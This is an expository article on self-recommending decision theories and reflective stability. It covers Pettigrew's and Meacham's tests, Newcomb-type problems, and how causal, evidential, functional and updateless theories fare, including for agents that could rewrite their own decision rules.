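# Self-recommending decision theories and reflective endorsement as a test of adequacy

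## What it means for a decision theory to recommend itself

A decision theory is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Given a decision problem and the beliefs, desires and other attitudes of the person facing it, the theory returns the options that person may rationally choose. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed many such theories, and anyone who wants to use one must first choose which. Decision theories apply to that choice too. A theory is self-recommending if it permits choosing itself, and self-undermining if it does not.

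Philosophers disagree about what this test shows. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, and they criticize one leading theory for not doing so. They report that some of its defenders accept this result and see nothing irrational in it. There is a parallel debate about belief, in which David Lewis called an inductive method immodest if it rates itself at least as accurate as any rival.

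### Expected utility

Pettigrew's running example is a patient who has one of two illnesses, but the doctor cannot tell which. Two medicines are available. The table lists utilities, which measure how much the patient values each result. Her present condition has a utility of 3.

| | Illness 1 | Illness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

The patient has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.4 in illness 1 and 0.6 in illness 2. To find the expected utility of a medicine she multiplies each utility by the credence in the matching illness and adds up:

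- Medicine 1: (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.4
- Medicine 2: (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) = 6

Expected utility theory permits an option only if no alternative has a higher expected utility, so here it permits only medicine 2. Maximin, a more cautious rule, permits an option only if its worst outcome is at least as good as that of any other option. It favours medicine 1, which cannot leave the patient worse off than she is.

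The sum assumes that the choice of medicine has no bearing on which illness the patient has. Leonard Savage built this assumption into his version of expected utility theory in 1954. Several of the best-known rival decision theories differ over what to do when it fails.

### Newcomb's problem and the theories it divides

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969, an agent may take both of two boxes or box B alone. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has gone away by the time the agent chooses.

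| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes expected utility in a form that leaves open how likely box B is to be full and whether that likelihood should vary with the act. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over all possible worlds *w*, of cr(*w* : *a*) × u(*w*), where u is the agent's utility function and cr(*w* : *a*) is a placeholder that different theories define differently.

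Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights the utility of each outcome *w* by the agent's credence in *w* given that she performs *a*. It therefore ranks acts by the outcomes she should expect if she learned that she performs them. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full. If utility is linear in dollars, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box.

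Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what the agent can expect them to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities in the expected-utility sum must depend on the options causally and not merely evidentially. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents of box B, so CDT uses the same probability *p* that the box is full when evaluating either act. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, so CDT prescribes taking both boxes.

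EDT does worse in the smoking lesion problem, where an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. CDT prescribes smoking to anyone who enjoys it. EDT in its standard form prescribes abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares devised functional decision theory (FDT) to prescribe both taking one box and smoking. A follower of FDT regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and selects the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on it. The predictor's forecast depends on that output because it rests on a model of the agent's reasoning, whereas the lesion does not depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT still lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if a mathematical function returned a different value from the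 one it does.

An updateless theory evaluates policies, which are mappings from possible observations to acts. It prescribes the act required by the policy that was best according to the agent's prior credences, regardless of what she has learned since. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she foresees that the agent would leave box A on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees two full boxes knows what they contain, so under both CDT and EDT she should take $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. Before the prediction, however, the policy of leaving box A was worth about $990,000, and the policy of taking both was worth about $11,000. An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 in box A, as does an agent who follows FDT.

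Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory combines choosing among policies with the idea that a decision is the output of an algorithm. A theory can have either feature without the other. For example, an updateless variant of CDT selects policies but still counts only their causal effects.

### Skyrms's question and Meacham's definition

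In 1982 Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a method for a whole sequence of decision problems is itself a decision problem, and that a sufficiently general rule of rational decision ought to apply to it. Meacham quotes this passage and takes from it the question of when a rule recommends itself. The answer depends on the sequence of problems the agent will face, which Skyrms called a world. He noted that a rule may recommend a conflicting rule in some worlds and itself in others.

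On Meacham's definition, a decision theory is self-recommending from a perspective when the comprehensive strategies its followers might act on are among those it ranks best from that perspective. A perspective is a pair of a credence function and a utility function. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns to every decision problem one of the acts available in it, where a decision problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and options at the time. To rank the strategies, one applies the theory to them from the given perspective, as if each were a single option.

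Both calculations are easy in a small case. Suppose the patient does not yet know which choice the clinic will put to her. It will be the choice between the two medicines with probability one half. Otherwise it will be a choice between a steady treatment, worth 5 under either illness, and a variable one, worth 8 under illness 1 and 4 under illness 2. Her credences are 0.4 in illness 1 and 0.6 in illness 2, so the steady treatment has an expected utility of 5 and the variable one 5.6. Each choice has two options, so she has four strategies.

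| Strategy | Expected utility | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1, steady treatment | 5.2 | 3 |
| Medicine 1, variable treatment | 5.5 | 3 |
| Medicine 2, steady treatment | 5.5 | 0 |
| Medicine 2, variable treatment | 5.8 | 0 |

A follower of expected utility theory would take medicine 2 or the variable treatment, depending on which choice arose, and that strategy has the highest expected utility of the four. A follower of Maximin would take medicine 1 or the steady treatment. This strategy has the lowest expected utility, but none is better by Maximin's measure, since no strategy guarantees more than 3. Both theories therefore recommend themselves, even though their followers would choose differently in either case.

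Pettigrew argues that each decision theory should be assessed by its own standards. A decision theory is a means to one's ends, and it may make up for bad results in one situation with good results in others. A fair assessment has to weigh these results against each other, which is itself a task for a decision theory. Using a rival theory for that task would beg the question. In his version of the test, a state of the higher-order problem specifies which decision problem the agent faces, what the world is like and how she will break a tie. The utility of a theory in that state is the utility of the option she picks by using it.

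### Failures that do not count

Meacham does not ask a theory to recommend itself from every perspective, and he excludes three kinds of agent from the test.

One of them expects her future credences to be faulty. She knows that a coin has landed heads and that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. From her current perspective, always betting on heads may well beat following EDT, because if she follows EDT she will bet according to whatever credences she has by then, and generous odds on tails could tempt her. The fault lies with her memory, since EDT would have served her well if she had remembered how the coin landed.

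Another agent now cares only about the happiness of sentient beings, but believes she will come to care only about money. By her present utilities, spending her whole life promoting happiness is better than following EDT, which would soon lead her to collect money at other people's expense. Again, this is not a flaw in EDT, since an EDT follower acts on whatever values she has at the time.

Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes there. EDT prescribes staying away. Yet the strategy of going to the bar and not drinking has a higher evidential expected utility than any strategy of staying at home, because evaluating a strategy means supposing that one sticks to it. The two halves of Meacham's definition differ here because her weakness affects what she would do as a follower of the theory, but not how good a strategy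 would be if she kept to it.

He therefore confines the test to agents who expect their utilities to stay fixed, who give negligible credence to departing from the rule, and who expect to update by conditionalisation. (Someone who conditionalises on learning *E* sets her new credence in any claim equal to her old credence in that claim given *E*.) The restriction is reasonable because EDT and CDT both work from the agent's current credences and utilities. Both would fail in the cases of the forgotten coin and the changed values for that same reason, so these failures cannot help anyone choose between them.

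Still, the restriction is not perfectly neutral. Meacham describes a "cohesive" decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theories, which ranks comprehensive strategies by the agent's initial credences and initial utilities. Someone who followed it would keep promoting happiness even after she came to value only money. Judged from her initial perspective, cohesive decision theory does not need cases of changed values to be excluded. It is a separate question whether a person who now wants only money has any reason to act this way.

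Meacham argues that EDT and CDT still fail even with all the exclusions in place. EDT fails in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent forgets nothing and her desires don't change. Pettigrew makes an assumption similar to the exclusion of lapses, namely that anyone who uses a theory picks an option the theory permits. This sets aside the possibility of a correct theory too complicated for anyone to apply.

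### Strong and weak versions of the test

Many theories permit more than one option in the same problem. Expected utility theory does this when two options tie, and some rules do it much more often. Two people can then follow the same theory and still act differently, so the theory could endorse one person's way of following it and not the other's.

Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, a lecture drawing on joint work with Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek, deals with this by means of picking strategies. A picking strategy takes a set of options and returns a probability for each, for instance a 70% chance of accepting a bet and a 30% chance of declining it. It picks for a theory if it gives positive probability only to options that the theory permits. The test then has several possible results, all relative to the agent's uncertainty about which decision problem she will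 face:

- A theory is *strongly self-recommending* if it permits all the picking strategies that pick for it.
- It is *weakly self-undermining* if it forbids some of them.
- It is *strongly self-undermining* if it forbids all of them.

Every theory is thus either strongly self-recommending or weakly self-undermining, and strongly self-undermining theories are extreme cases of the second kind. Meacham's definition, read literally, sets the strong standard, because it requires all the strategies that describe a follower's behaviour to be among the best, not just one of those strategies. A theory that is weakly but not strongly self-undermining still approves of some ways of following it, so whether it "recommends itself" depends on whether the phrase requires approval of every way of following it or only some.

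Pettigrew explains the definitions in terms of letting other people choose for you. If your theory is strongly self-recommending, you would be content to let anyone who uses it choose for you. If it is weakly self-undermining, you would turn down at least some of its other users, and if it is strongly self-undermining, you would turn down all of them.

In his example, Verity may have the chance to buy a bet that pays £10 if the tennis player Paolini wins her match. She does not know the price. Suppose she thinks every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely, values money in proportion to its amount, and has a credence of 1/3 that Paolini will win. Following expected utility theory, she would buy at any price below about £3.33. A delegate with a credence of 1/2 would buy at any price up to £5, so would sometimes pay up to £1.67 more than Verity thinks the bet is worth. Averaged over all the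 prices, she expects the delegate's higher credence to cost her about 14 pence. Verity will happily delegate to someone who maximises expected utility with her own credence of 1/3, but not to anyone with a different credence.

If Verity instead follows a theory that lets her give extra weight to bad outcomes, she may be unwilling to delegate even to someone who shares her credence, theory and exact attitude to risk, which is a case of strong self-undermining.

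Whether a decision theory recommends itself depends on which decision problems the agent expects to face. The blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022) stated the test for an agent who considers every possible decision problem equally likely. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek claim that theories which accommodate risk undermine themselves for some ways of being uncertain about which decision one will face. A single such way is enough to support the claim, and the theory may still pass the test for many others. To show that a theory is not self-undermining, one has to show that it passes for every relevant way of being uncertain.

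### Adopting a theory, keeping it, and standing by an act

As Meacham and Pettigrew define the test, a theory passes if adopting it is permissible by its own lights. This is easy to confuse with reflective stability. An agent already using a theory is reflectively stable if it would keep that theory even if it could replace it. Interest in stability comes largely from people who think about artificial agents that can rewrite themselves. In the online post *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky predicted that any self-modifying agent that expected to face problems like Newcomb's would soon stop using classical CDT, and he looked for a theory whose answers were already "reflectively consistent".

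Soares and Fallenstein use "unstable under reflection" and "not self-recommending" for the same property, but their own example gives a reason to distinguish them. A CDT agent learns that someone is about to copy it and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2. If it does nothing, both will defect and each will get 1, so CDT prescribes the rewriting.

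Suppose, however, that the agent misses this opportunity and gets another one after the copying. Its choice can no longer causally influence the copy. Whatever the probability *p* that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so CDT now recommends staying with CDT. The agent's preferences are the same, and only the date has changed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a general pattern in which CDT recommends that an agent drop it for future dilemmas of this kind but keep it for those already under way. An agent can therefore keep a theory that it would not have chosen to start with. It can also get some of the benefits of a different theory without changing theories, if it can irrevocably commit itself now to a future course of action.

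Self-recommendation differs from ratifiability, which applies to single acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided to perform it. In a story by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which Meacham discusses, Death makes a very reliable prediction, weeks in advance, of whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and writes in his appointment book that he will meet him there. If the man follows CDT and settles on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is waiting there and that Damascus would be better. If he settles on Damascus, the same reasoning favours Aleppo, so neither act is ratifiable. But this gives him no reason to wish for another decision theory, at least if Death can foresee even a coin toss, because every rule for choosing between the cities leads to much the same outcome.

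In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who has decided to take both boxes expects box B to be empty. She still prefers $1,000 to nothing, so her act is ratifiable. But if she could have bound herself before the predictor made the forecast, she would have bound herself to take only box B.

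## The view that a correct theory must recommend itself

Pettigrew first proposed the test in a July 2022 blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories*, where he suspected that someone had already explored the idea. Skyrms had raised the question forty years earlier. Pettigrew has since defended the test with two main arguments. One concerns how well decision theories serve the people who use them, and the other derives a contradiction from the assumption that a self-undermining theory is correct.

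On both arguments, failing the test counts against a theory, but passing it is no evidence that the theory is correct. For example, a rule that permits every available option also permits its own use, yet it is plainly not the correct theory of rational choice. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore use the test only to rule out candidate theories.

### Judging theories by their results

Philosophers often argue about decision theories by appealing to intuitions about particular choices. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, whatever utilities a person assigns to the sums of money.

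Other intuitions favour general principles. According to the Independence Axiom, anyone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third option. The Allais preferences violate this axiom. Pettigrew expects a stalemate, because one person may find the preferences more compelling and another the axiom. Someone who finds both compelling may be unable to tell which intuition is stronger.

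He looks for common ground in the purpose of a decision theory, which takes a person's ends as given, good or bad, and identifies rational means to them. If both sides accept this, they can compare theories by how well each gets people what they want.

Money pump arguments are already meant to do this. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She chooses B over A, pays a little to swap B for C, and pays again to swap C for A. She ends up with A after paying twice, when she could have taken A at the start and paid nothing.

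Pettigrew gives a similar argument against Maximin. An agent faces two decisions in turn, each between a sure gain and a bet on tomorrow's weather.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| First decision: sure gain | 1 | 1 |
| First decision: bet | 3 | 0 |
| Second decision: sure gain | 1 | 1 |
| Second decision: bet | 0 | 3 |
| Total from both sure gains | 2 | 2 |
| Total from both bets | 3 | 3 |

Maximin requires the agent to take the sure gain each time, because either bet might yield nothing. She ends up with 2, although taking both bets would have given her 3 whatever the weather. Maximin itself forbids choosing an option when another is better in every state of the world, so this comparison does not beg the question against it.

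Even so, Pettigrew does not think the example refutes Maximin. The example covers only this pair of decisions and others with the same structure, and Maximin may do well enough in other decisions to make up for doing badly in these.

In his 2025 lecture, Pettigrew describes an agent for whom this is true. She follows Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets her give extra weight to bad outcomes. She is very cautious, and values a gamble at its worst outcome plus each further improvement multiplied by the cube of her probability of getting it. She is offered a bet on which she would gain 2 if Paolini wins and lose 1 if Paolini loses, which she thinks equally likely. The bet is worth −1 + 3 × (1/2)³ = −0.625 to her, so she declines it. She also declines the reverse bet, on which she would gain 2 if Paolini loses and lose 1 if Paolini wins. Yet together the two bets would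 have gained her 1 for certain, and her theory would have recommended accepting both if she had known both were coming.

Suppose she thinks the second offer is equally likely to be the reverse bet or a repeat of the first, and she must decide on the first bet without knowing which will follow. If she accepts everything, she gains 1 for certain when the second offer is the reverse bet, and either gains 4 or loses 2 when it is a repeat. By her measure, this plan is worth −2 + 3 × (3/4)³ + 3 × (1/4)³, or about −0.69. Accepting the first bet and then only the reverse bet is worth about −0.14. Declining everything is worth 0, more than any other plan she can carry out. Her theory thus endorses declining both bets, even though she then misses a certain gain in one of the two cases.

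A fair assessment therefore has to cover many situations. Expected utility theory beats every theory that disagrees with it if we average each theory's results over all the decision problems one might face, but as Pettigrew observes in *Self-recommending decision theories*, averaging amounts to maximising expected utility with equal credence in every problem. A follower of Maximin would compare worst results instead. Pettigrew therefore judges each theory by its own standard, and Maximin passes despite its trouble with the weather bets. Someone who will face only one of those two decisions is sure to get 1 by following Maximin, but might get nothing by betting.

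Because this test judges a theory by its own standards, a failure can't be attributed to a biased judge. But the result still depends on how likely the agent thinks each decision problem is, so Pettigrew's complaint about money pumps can also be made against his own test. He accepts this in the blog post. He finds a pair of decision problems for which Buchak's theory recommends another rule over itself, then says it would be unfair to criticise the theory for this, since it might do better on other problems. He then considers a much larger set of problems.

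Pettigrew and colleagues consider whether one failure might be enough after all. They compare the test with Dutch book arguments, in which a bookie offers someone several bets that are each acceptable by her credences but together guarantee a loss. She may never meet such a bookie, but a common answer is that the mere possibility exposes an inconsistency in her attitudes, because she judges the same decision differently when it is presented differently. Pettigrew rejected this answer in earlier work and instead asked how credences perform across many plausible ways of being uncertain about future decisions. By the same standard, a self-undermining theory has a serious problem only if it fails for a wide range of such uncertainties. It cannot fail for all of them, since a theory always recommends itself when the agent is certain which decision she will face.

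### The argument by contradiction

Pettigrew's other argument does not require any weighing of good results against bad. It has four steps:

1. Suppose that a self-undermining theory is correct, so that it forbids exactly those options that it is irrational to choose.
2. Because the theory is self-undermining, using it is one of the options it forbids.
3. Using the theory is therefore irrational.
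4. But it cannot be irrational to use the correct theory of rational choice.

The third and fourth steps contradict each other, so the theory is incorrect. If the argument works, a single case is enough to show that a theory is incorrect, because a correct theory is right about everything, including its own use.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Pettigrew treats as more or less obvious. The step has some plausibility. Using a theory means choosing an option it permits in whatever decision problem comes up. If the theory is correct, each of these choices is rational, and it would be strange if a strategy made up entirely of rational choices were irrational to adopt.

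However, this reasoning moves from the individual picks to the strategy. The agent chooses a strategy before she knows which decision she will face, and chooses an option once she knows. These are different decision problems, and someone can consistently hold that each pick would be rational in its own problem but the strategy is not rational in the earlier one. Philosophers who think a correct theory may tell its followers to use a different one reject the fourth step. The argument gives them no independent reason to accept it, though it does show what they must deny.

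A defender could instead reject the second step by saying that the theory is meant only for ordinary choices, such as which medicine to take, and not for choices between decision theories. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that the theories they criticise are meant to be universal. What these theories prescribe depends only on the probabilities and utilities of the possible outcomes. For every choice between strategies there is an ordinary choice with the same probabilities and utilities, so a theory that covers one covers the other. Anyone who treats them differently has to explain why the subject matter of a choice should make a difference.

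The fourth step also faces the practical objection that the correct theory might be too complicated for anyone to work out what it prescribes. Trying to use it would then be a bad idea, even though all its verdicts were true. Pettigrew answers that he is discussing only ideal users. He and his colleagues give the same answer about theories that take a lot of effort to apply when an easier approximation would do nearly as well, and about people who tend to go wrong when they try to apply a theory. A self-undermining theory forbids its own use even when using it takes no effort and every attempt succeeds.

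This answers the objection, because the argument depends only on the weaker claim that an ideal agent cannot be irrational in using the correct theory. But it also limits what ordinary people can learn from the test. A patient with ten minutes to choose a medicine may do better with a rule of thumb than with a theory that passes the test.

### Conflicting advice

Pettigrew and colleagues also object that a self-undermining theory makes conflicting recommendations. An investor may get to choose between a safe stock worth £1 million and a risky one worth £5 million, or nothing if the company goes bust. She thinks the chance of the company going bust is 1 in 11, and her decision theory recommends the risky stock. But her credence that she will have this choice is only 11%. Otherwise she will receive £1 million.

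Before she finds out, she must tell her stockbroker which of two stocks to buy. The safe stock will give her £1 million for certain. The risky one has a 10% chance of giving her £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. These are the first two options in Allais's example. If her theory endorses the usual preference for the certain million, it must recommend telling the broker to buy the safe stock, although it would recommend that she buy the risky one herself. The paper likens this to David Lewis's example of a consumer magazine that recommends a rival magazine and rates itself unacceptable.

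Suppose she has left no instructions and now faces the choice between the two stocks. Her theory prescribes the risky one, but the strategy it ranked highest prescribes the safe one. If the theory is correct, she was rationally required to adopt a strategy that prescribes an irrational choice.

People sometimes have good reasons to restrict their own future choices. Ulysses had his sailors bind him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change his desires or overpower his judgement. A follower of CDT would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction because this would cause the predictor to fill box B. Neither reason applies to the investor. Her desires and her opinion of the company stay the same, she has perfect self-control, and her instructions affect neither the company nor the choice she will be offered.

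The authors therefore suggest a limited claim: a correct theory should not create such dilemmas, at least when the choice of strategy neither affects nor gives evidence about which problems the agent will face or how good the options in them will be. This restriction excludes Newcomb's problem. In his lecture, Pettigrew worries that every theory designed for problems like Newcomb's may be self-undermining. If so, the argument by contradiction needs a similar restriction, or it would rule out all of these theories.

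Defenders of resolute choice, including Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, hold that the investor should use her theory to choose a strategy and then stick to it, even if she would later prefer to do something else. She would then buy the safe stock. This removes the dilemma, but she no longer applies her theory to the choice between the stocks. Her reason for choosing the safe stock has to come from the earlier plan, and a resolute chooser must explain why that plan should still bind her. Pettigrew lists resolute choice among the defences against money pumps, but not among those that his own objection avoids.

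### Three replies to money pumps

Pettigrew claims that his objection avoids three other standard replies. One is that a money pump argument adds up the results of several decisions, as the weather example does when it counts two gains of 1 as a total of 2. Doing this with real goods requires a commodity of which each extra unit is worth as much to the agent as the last, and there may be no such commodity. Pettigrew's test doesn't require adding up results, because the agent will face only one decision, although she does not know which.

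Other critics treat a person as a series of selves, or time-slices, at different times. If each self makes one decision and together their decisions guarantee a loss, it does not follow that any of them was irrational. Pettigrew replies that a theory can fail his test even when the agent will face only one decision problem. This reply defends the argument by contradiction better than it defends the objection about conflicting advice. The investor's theory recommends the safe strategy before she knows whether she will have the choice, and the risky stock once she knows she has it. Someone who believes in time-slices can say that her later self has no obligation to follow a plan her earlier self would have preferred.

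The remaining reply distinguishes losses that a theory permits from losses that it requires. Some theories for agents with a range of credences, rather than a single precise one, let the agent accept or decline each of the two opposite bets on Paolini. She may decline both and miss a certain gain, but she may also accept both. Defenders of these theories say that an optional loss is no sign of irrationality. They cannot give this reply when the theory permits each pick but forbids the strategy made up of those picks, because the theory itself then counts the strategy as irrational.

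Even so, such a theory may be only weakly self-undermining, in which case the argument by contradiction does not refute it. To extend the argument to these theories, Pettigrew would need the stronger premise that every way of following the correct theory is rational to adopt.

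## The view that stability under self-modification points to the right theory

Pettigrew and his colleagues use self-recommendation only to rule theories out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers working on the foundations of artificial intelligence also use a similar test to look for the right theory. They ask which decision theory an agent would keep if it were free to switch to another. CDT and EDT do badly on this test, while functional decision theory (FDT) and the updateless theories do well.

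Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers gain more utility than followers of CDT or EDT. This test is closely connected to stability under self-modification, because an agent that can foresee doing better under another theory has a reason to switch to it.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A person who loses faith in her decision theory may go on choosing as before, but a program that can edit its own code can replace its decision rule with one it expects to serve its goals better. The old rule will then no longer govern its choices. Anyone who designs such a program therefore needs to know which rules it would keep.

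Wei Dai had this kind of agent in mind in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a string of bits that represents all its memories and sensory data, and to consider how it should choose an output. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky briefly summarizes his own theory as saying that an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

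Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. Because the wish is enough, the test also applies to people, who cannot rewrite themselves. A causal decision theorist might pass only because she is so proud of her reasoning that no sum of money could persuade her to give it up. Yudkowsky sets this case aside, since the test is informative only for agents who value a theory for its results and not for its own sake.

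Approving a successor of one's own kind is also a weaker condition than approving only such successors. A satisficer may accept any plan whose expected utility exceeds some threshold, and does nothing if it finds no such plan. It may build another satisficer if doing so would exceed the threshold, but it may equally turn itself into an expected utility maximiser if that would exceed the threshold too. It is therefore self-recommending but not reflectively stable.

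A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors like Newcomb's fails even the easier test because, if it can rewrite itself before the prediction, it approves only successors that do not follow CDT.

### The case against causal decision theory

A CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem would bind herself to taking only box B before the prediction, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because doing so would not help her health even before the cancer spread. Causal decision theorists usually treat the two problems as alike, yet a CDT agent who considers them early enough treats them differently. In each problem, FDT prescribes the action she would have wanted to commit herself to.

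Supporters of FDT conclude that CDT does not endorse itself and needs outside help to do well by its own standard. A CDT agent can expect the million only if she hears about the problem in time and can bind or rewrite herself. If she finds the boxes after the predictor has left, she will probably get $1,000.

Yudkowsky contrasts her with an agent called Gloria, who works out what she would earn from each disposition to choose and acts on the best one. Gloria doesn't need a warning or a commitment. He suggests that a CDT agent worried about meeting such problems unprepared would resolve to always do what Gloria would do, and that this would turn her into Gloria.

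CDT recommends a narrower resolution. As in the earlier example of the copied agent, it recommends a successor that cooperates only with copies made after the change. Supporters of FDT find this dividing line arbitrary and ask why anyone willing to make this change would not adopt FDT outright. This is the weakest part of their case, because CDT gives a reason for the line, which is that causes precede their effects. The inelegance also belongs to the rule that CDT recommends rather than to CDT itself, and a simple standard of success can recommend a complicated way of meeting it.

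Yudkowsky makes a parallel complaint against EDT. In his example, a clinical trial randomly assigns each subject one of two sodas. The first creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second creates one for vanilla. Only subjects given the first soda will receive $1,000,000, but anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000, whichever soda they drank. Of those who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the soda that creates a desire for it. After drinking her soda, an EDT agent chooses chocolate because this is evidence that she will receive the million. Before drinking, she would rather commit to vanilla, because that commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get.

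### Why an updateless theory endorses itself

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate FDT's stability with a case of blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish damaging information unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. It would also hurt the blackmailer, and she cannot stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. She always recognises people who would pay, but she mistakes someone who would refuse for someone who would pay with probability 0.0009.

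| Policy on receiving the letter | Expected loss before any letter | Loss once the letter has come |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | $900 | $1,000,000 |

Followers of CDT and EDT pay when the letter comes, because the program is already running. Beforehand, both would have given money for a way to commit themselves to refusing. A follower of FDT or of an updateless theory goes by the middle column at both times, so she refuses even with the letter in her hand. If the blackmailer's error rate were 0.0011, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

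The general argument for an updateless theory has five steps:

1. Let P be the agent's prior credences and u her utilities. The value of a policy π is V(π) = Σ P(*w* : π) × u(*w*), summed over all possible worlds *w*, where P(*w* : π) is her prior credence in *w* on the supposition that π is her policy.
2. The theory selects a policy π* with the highest value. After any observation, it prescribes the act that π* assigns to that observation.
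3. Every decision theory determines what its followers would do after each observation, so adopting a theory means adopting a policy. If nothing else about the theory affects the results, the value of adopting it is the value of its policy.
4. No policy has a higher value than π*, so no other theory is better to adopt.
5. Suppose the agent gets a chance to switch theories after an observation. Accepting is one more act that a policy can assign to that observation, and no policy that includes it has a higher value than π*. She therefore has no reason to switch.

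CDT and EDT fail at the last step. After the agent observes something, they rank her options by her new credences, and the policy that looked best beforehand may no longer look best. An updateless theory ranks acts and policies by the same standard, which never changes.

The result seems to follow from the definition. The theory recommends carrying out the best policy, so it also recommends a theory that does so. By the same argument, a rule that selected the policy with the *lowest* expected utility would recommend itself, and nobody should follow that rule. An updateless theory therefore needs other support, such as the usual arguments for maximising expected utility.

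Besides the definition, step 3 requires the theory to treat having a policy and adopting a theory as having the same consequences. The updateless variant of CDT may not do this. If it evaluates policies by what they can cause once the predictor has made her forecast, it favours taking both boxes. Before the forecast, however, it would have favoured adopting a one-boxing theory, because this would have caused her to fill box B. FDT avoids this conflict by treating the forecast as dependent on the agent's decision function, no matter when the agent decides. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in a restricted class of problems.

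Stability also requires an agent who sees two full boxes to leave the $1,000 behind, knowing that this makes her $1,000 poorer. Critics of updateless theories find it more plausible that a rational choice never makes things worse for certain than that a correct theory must endorse itself. No theory can satisfy both requirements in this problem. Supporters of updateless theories answer that following the critics' principle as a general policy makes things worse. That is true by the standard of the prior, but the two sides disagree about whether the prior is the right standard.

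### Dependence on the prior

An updateless agent endorses her theory together with particular prior credences. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on heads.

An agent whose prior credence in heads was 0.5 values the policy of paying at (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = $4,950. Another agent, whose prior credence in heads was 0.995, values it at (0.005 × $10,000) − (0.995 × $100) = −$49.50. The coin lands heads, and both agents see it. They now agree about everything that will affect them, but the first pays $100 and the second refuses. Each approves of her own policy and would reject the other's. The argument for self-endorsement cannot show which of them is right, because its first step assumes the prior P.

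It is also unclear which credences should count as the prior of someone who has been learning all her life. If she uses her credences on the day she adopts the theory, she has updated on the coin tosses she saw before then but will not update on later ones. The date of adoption then matters, which is what supporters of FDT dislike about CDT's successor. If she uses earlier credences, she has to act on probabilities that she no longer accepts and may be unable to reconstruct.

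### Fair problems

No theory is stable in every possible problem. Suppose a mind reader will inspect agents tomorrow and give $1,000,000 to those who follow EDT. Followers of CDT and FDT who could rewrite themselves tonight would become followers of EDT. If the mind reader instead rewarded agents who chose options in alphabetical order, followers of all three theories would adopt that rule. The reward would not make choosing alphabetically any more rational, so Yudkowsky and his colleagues exclude such cases from the test.

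Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in that problem. Newcomb's problem qualifies, because the predictor rewards everyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. A prize for people who would take both boxes in some *other* problem does not qualify. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem does not qualify either. In that version, the predictor leaves box B empty if she foresees that the agent will decide by tossing a coin, so an agent who took one box because of a coin toss would do worse than one who took it after reflection.

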